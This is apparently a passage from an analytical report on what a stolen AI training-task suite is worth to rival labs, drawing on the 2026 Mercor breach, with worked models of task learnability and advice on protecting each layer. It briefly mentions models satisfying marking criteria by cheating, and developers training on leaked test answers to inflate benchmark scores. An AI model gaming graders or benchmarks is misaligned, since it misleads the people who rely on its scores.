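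According to the same article, Moonshot's training system can run more than 10,000 environment instances at once, so trailing labs do not necessarily lack such systems. The founder's remark about how hard it is to build large reinforcement learning pipelines probably applies more to smaller labs than to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Experience is harder to judge. American labs ask for an average of 5.5 years of previous work, while Chinese labs ask for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only the postings that name a figure. DeepSeek's chief executive says the company hires for ability, and the Chinese labs' models suggest that young staff can train models well. Checking graders for subtle faults may depend more on experience, but the postings don't show whether it does.

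A simple calculation shows how compute and tasks limit each other. Erdil and colleagues' estimate comes to $2,400 of compute per task. With $T$ suitable tasks and a reinforcement learning budget $B$, the number a lab can use is

$$\min\left(T,\ \frac{B}{\$2{,}400}\right).$$

Suppose a lab has a compute budget of $24 million, enough for 10,000 tasks, but has only 2,000 good ones. A stolen set of 10,000 suitable tasks would let it use 8,000 more, which would have cost $1.6 million to $16 million to buy. If its compute budget were $4.8 million, its own 2,000 tasks would be enough to use all of it, and the stolen set would help only where its tasks were better than the ones they replaced. Qwen's position in January looks closer to the first case, but a lab that has since moved most of its machines to reinforcement learning could be in the second.

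## What a stolen suite is worth as the months pass

The closest thing to a real case of a stolen suite is the breach of Mercor, a data vendor whose files the hacking group Lapsus$ put up for sale in spring 2026. The breach gives some idea of what labs fear from such a theft, but it provides no measurements of what a rival would gain, so that has to be estimated with a worked example.

### The Mercor breach

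In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The malware collected login credentials from companies that installed the tool, including Mercor. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor sent this notice to the experts it pays, so the notice covers only their personal information.

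The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists what the thieves reportedly took, based on court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These add up to slightly more than the four terabytes Lapsus$ claimed to have. But training tasks can be very small, and they could easily be in the source code or the database. If each task's instruction and marking criteria took up 100 kilobytes, 9,000 tasks would fit into one gigabyte.

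Lapsus$ published samples to support its claim. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes them as apparent Slack messages, internal ticketing records and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. None of these is an environment. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

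Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days. The Next Web attributes this mainly to the possible exposure of training methods, such as how a lab selects its data and how it tells experts to label it. Mercor worked for several competing labs, so one breach could have exposed the methods of all of them. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

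Mercor (2026) announced in June that its investigation, which involved Google's security firm Mandiant, was complete. The company says the breach had little effect on customers' data because many customers work on their own platforms, but it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It gave each customer separate findings in private, so the labs probably know more than the public does.

Mercor's business kept growing. In July, 茄子 still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers, and the company's June revenue was $2 billion at an annual rate, well above its average for the first half of the year. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was telling investors it could raise money at twice its October valuation. The labs evidently still wanted Mercor's experts, but they would have wanted them whether or not the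 stolen files were useful to a rival.

Nobody has publicly shown that a lab bought the data or trained on it. It is also unclear whether the files included working environments and graders, or only written tasks and marking criteria. Kannegieter suggests that more sophisticated hackers may also have got in without announcing it, but calls this speculation.

Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a lab had trained on stolen tasks. They could check whether its model does better on those tasks than on new ones of the same kind, but reinforcement learning on the stolen suite might leave no such gap. In the software experiment by Decugis and colleagues, the model did as well on tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had practised.

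### One theft, month by month

Suppose a thief copies 9,000 tasks, divided equally into new, half-learned and retired layers. On the day of the theft, the owner's model passes the new tasks 0.3 to 14 percent of the time, the half-learned tasks 14 to 90 percent, and the retired tasks 90 to 99.8 percent. Within each layer, the tasks are evenly spaced on the log-odds scale. A task counts as learnable for a model that passes it 2.5 to 90 percent of the time, the same limits as in the earlier filtering example.

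Every model gains 0.4 log-odds units a month on every task, which is within the range estimated earlier for single tasks. A near rival is three months (1.2 units) behind the owner, and a distant rival is 12 months (4.8 units) behind. For now, nobody trains on the tasks, so only general progress makes them easier.

If the owner's log-odds on a task were $x$ on the day of the theft, then $t$ months later the log-odds of a model that is $L$ months behind are $x + 0.4(t - L)$. The task is learnable for that model while

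$$-3.66 \le x + 0.4(t - L) \le 2.20.$$

For the owner, $L$ is zero. The table gives the share of the 9,000 tasks that each model can learn from.

| Months after the theft | Owner | Near rival | Distant rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| 6 | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| 12 | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| 18 | 7% | 17% | 47% |

After 18 months, the owner's model has outgrown nearly the whole suite, while the distant rival's can still learn from almost half of it. Both models outgrow the suite at the same rate, but the distant rival is a year behind, so at month 12 its model is as good as the owner's was on the day of the theft.

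Every model in this example takes about 15 months to go from 2.5 to 90 percent on a task. After the theft, the average task will be learnable for another 6 months for the owner, nearly 8 for the near rival and 12 for the distant rival. The distant rival can therefore get more from the suite than the owner can from then on, but no more than the owner gets over a task's whole life.

The two rivals also learn from different parts of the copy:

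| Months after the theft | Near: new | Near: half-learned | Near: retired | Distant: new | Distant: half-learned | Distant: retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 100% | 30% | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| 6 | 77% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| 18 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The distant rival starts with the retired tasks and takes more than a year to reach most of the new ones. If the thief had copied only the new tasks, this rival would have had nothing to learn from for the first seven months.

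The cost of buying similar tasks gives a rough value for the copy. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks that the near rival can learn from would cost $0.9 million to $9 million on the day of the theft, but $0.3 million to $3 million after 18 months. For the distant rival, the figure stays at roughly $0.8 million to $8 million. These are upper limits if equivalent tasks are on sale, but the copy could be worth more if no vendor will sell them.

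### Which assumptions matter most

The pace of progress matters much more for the near rival than for the distant one. After 18 months, the near rival could still learn from 24 percent of the suite if the pace is 0.34 units a month, but from almost none of it if the pace is 0.53. For the distant rival, the same change only moves the share between 49 and 40 percent.

A rival that is further behind doesn't always gain more from the copy. A rival two years behind could learn from only 2 percent of the suite at first, because even most of the retired tasks would be too hard for it. If it kept up with the general pace of progress, it could learn from 42 percent after a year. Until then, it would get more from easier tasks that anyone can download.

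Training on the tasks uses them up faster. If the distant rival completed three runs on the copy within 18 months, and each added 1.3 units as in the software experiment, the learnable share at the end would be 14 percent instead of 47. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the general pace already includes the results of labs' ordinary training. The lower share also isn't a loss to the rival, since it would have gained from those runs.

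Delay only reduces what a stolen suite is worth to the thief, who may have to rebuild the software that the environments run on and find out which graders still work. If this takes six months, the near rival loses 38 percent of the remaining useful time and the distant rival loses 24 percent.

The example also assumes that the rivals improve as fast as the owner. The copy would stay useful for longer to a lab that improved more slowly. If the distant rival improved only half as fast, for instance, it would take 18 months to reach the near rival's starting point.

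### What the owner loses

After a theft, the owner still has its files and can train on them. It mainly loses exclusivity, reliable test scores and the secrecy of its plans, and none of these losses simply equals the rival's gain. A distant rival could get a year of useful training from retired tasks without taking any customers from the owner. A near rival might gain much less but use it to release a competing product a few weeks earlier, which could hurt the owner more.

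The price of exclusivity gives a rough idea of that part of the loss. In the earlier example, a lab paid $1.2 million extra to keep a suite to itself, and the value of exclusion faded with an average life of $\tau$ months. If exclusivity was worth exactly what the lab paid, a theft after $m$ months destroys

$$\$1.2\text{ million} \times e^{-m/\tau}.$$

For a theft after six months, that is about $160,000 if $\tau$ is three months and $930,000 if it is two years. The calculation assumes that the theft ends exclusivity completely, which might happen if the thief sells to everyone, as Lapsus$ allegedly offered to do with the Mercor data. Each buyer could gain from its copy, but once exclusivity is gone, further sales don't add to the owner's loss of it.

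A leak can also damage test scores, because labs keep some tasks out of training to measure progress. If those tasks become public, a developer can train on the answers, by accident or on purpose. There may already be a market for test questions. In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a Chinese article about AI data companies, 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026) relay reports that some in the industry buy them to raise benchmark scores.

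Suppose a model would honestly pass a share $q$ of a test, but it has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks. Its score becomes

$$q + c(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 40 percent and the model has memorised a quarter of the answers, it scores 55 percent. The gain of 0.61 log-odds units is as much as the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose in nearly four months. An owner comparing itself with this rival would think the rival was much closer than it was.

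The owner's scores stay reliable as long as its models never see the leaked files. If the files spread across the internet, they may end up in the text used to pretrain its next model. The owner knows what it wrote and can filter out exact copies, but translations and discussions of the answers are harder to catch. Replacing the test also takes care. When OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public test it has since stopped using, it found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, according to 黄小艺 and 王兆洋.

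A copy also reveals what the owner is working on. A thousand new tasks about insurance claims suggest a product for insurers, and the pass rates next to them show how far along it is. A rival can learn this by reading the files, without running any rollouts or having a model that can solve the tasks. This information goes out of date once the owner releases the product, which may be within months. Information about method, such as how to write marking criteria that a model can't easily satisfy by cheating, stays useful for longer. Meta's reaction to the Mercor breach makes sense if the company was worried about losing this kind of knowledge, even if the files contained no complete environment.

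### How long to guard each layer

In the example, a rival outgrows a task $L$ months after the owner does. The owner should therefore guard a task for as long as its own model needs to reach a 90 percent pass rate, plus the lag of the most distant rival it cares about. For a task in the middle of each layer, this gives:

| Layer | Owner's pass rate at the theft | Near rival outgrows it | Distant rival outgrows it |
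|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | After 18 months | After 27 months |
| Half-learned | 55% | After 8 months | After 17 months |
| Retired | 98.5% | Already has | After 7 months |

New tasks need guarding the longest, but a task should not move to a less secure server on the day it is retired. On the day of the theft, retired tasks make up about four fifths of what the distant rival can learn from, compared with one fifth for the near rival. An owner worried about rivals a year behind should keep protecting a task just as well for about a year after retiring it, and about three months longer if it retires tasks at a pass rate of 70 percent instead of 90.

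Pass rates don't determine how long the other layers need protection:

- Graders and task generators need it for as long as the owner uses them for new tasks, or until anyone can build equally good ones cheaply. That could easily be longer than for any individual task.
- Test tasks need it until the owner stops relying on their scores. Unlike a training task, a test task can lose most of its value on the day it leaks.
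- Pass-rate records and plans are most sensitive before the owner releases the product they describe. Old records are less revealing, but they can still help a distant rival put the retired tasks in order.
- Successful rollouts need at least as much protection as their tasks, because a rival can imitate them even when its own model fails every attempt.

Moving retired tasks to an offline archive would make them much harder to steal while keeping them available to their owner, which deletion would not. Tasks that suit a trailing lab's model also suit the owner's own weaker models, such as a small, cheap version of its main product or a new base model that hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning. The owner can also use them to check whether a later model has lost an old skill, and might be able to sell them to a trailing lab. Deleting the owner's copies also wouldn't remove any that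 a vendor still holds.

Releasing retired tasks to the public is riskier if the owner wants to keep its lead. Labs about a year behind would get the practice material that suits them best for free. The release could also expose graders that the owner still uses on new tasks. Xiaomi published its environments anyway, and a lab that wants to help researchers or attract developers may have good reason to do the same. Waiting a year after retirement to release the tasks would remove most of the benefit to rivals up to a year behind, but the tasks would still be useful to researchers with smaller models.

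The Mercor breach also suggests that labs should consider where they keep a suite. Mercor maintains that many customers avoided exposure because they worked on their own platforms. If so, a lab can reduce its risk by having outside experts work inside the lab's own systems and leaving no complete copy with the vendor. This doesn't protect off-the-shelf suites, because the vendor needs its own copy to sell. Kannegieter argues that the American government should help secure important data vendors by testing their defences and sharing intelligence about threats, much as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors.
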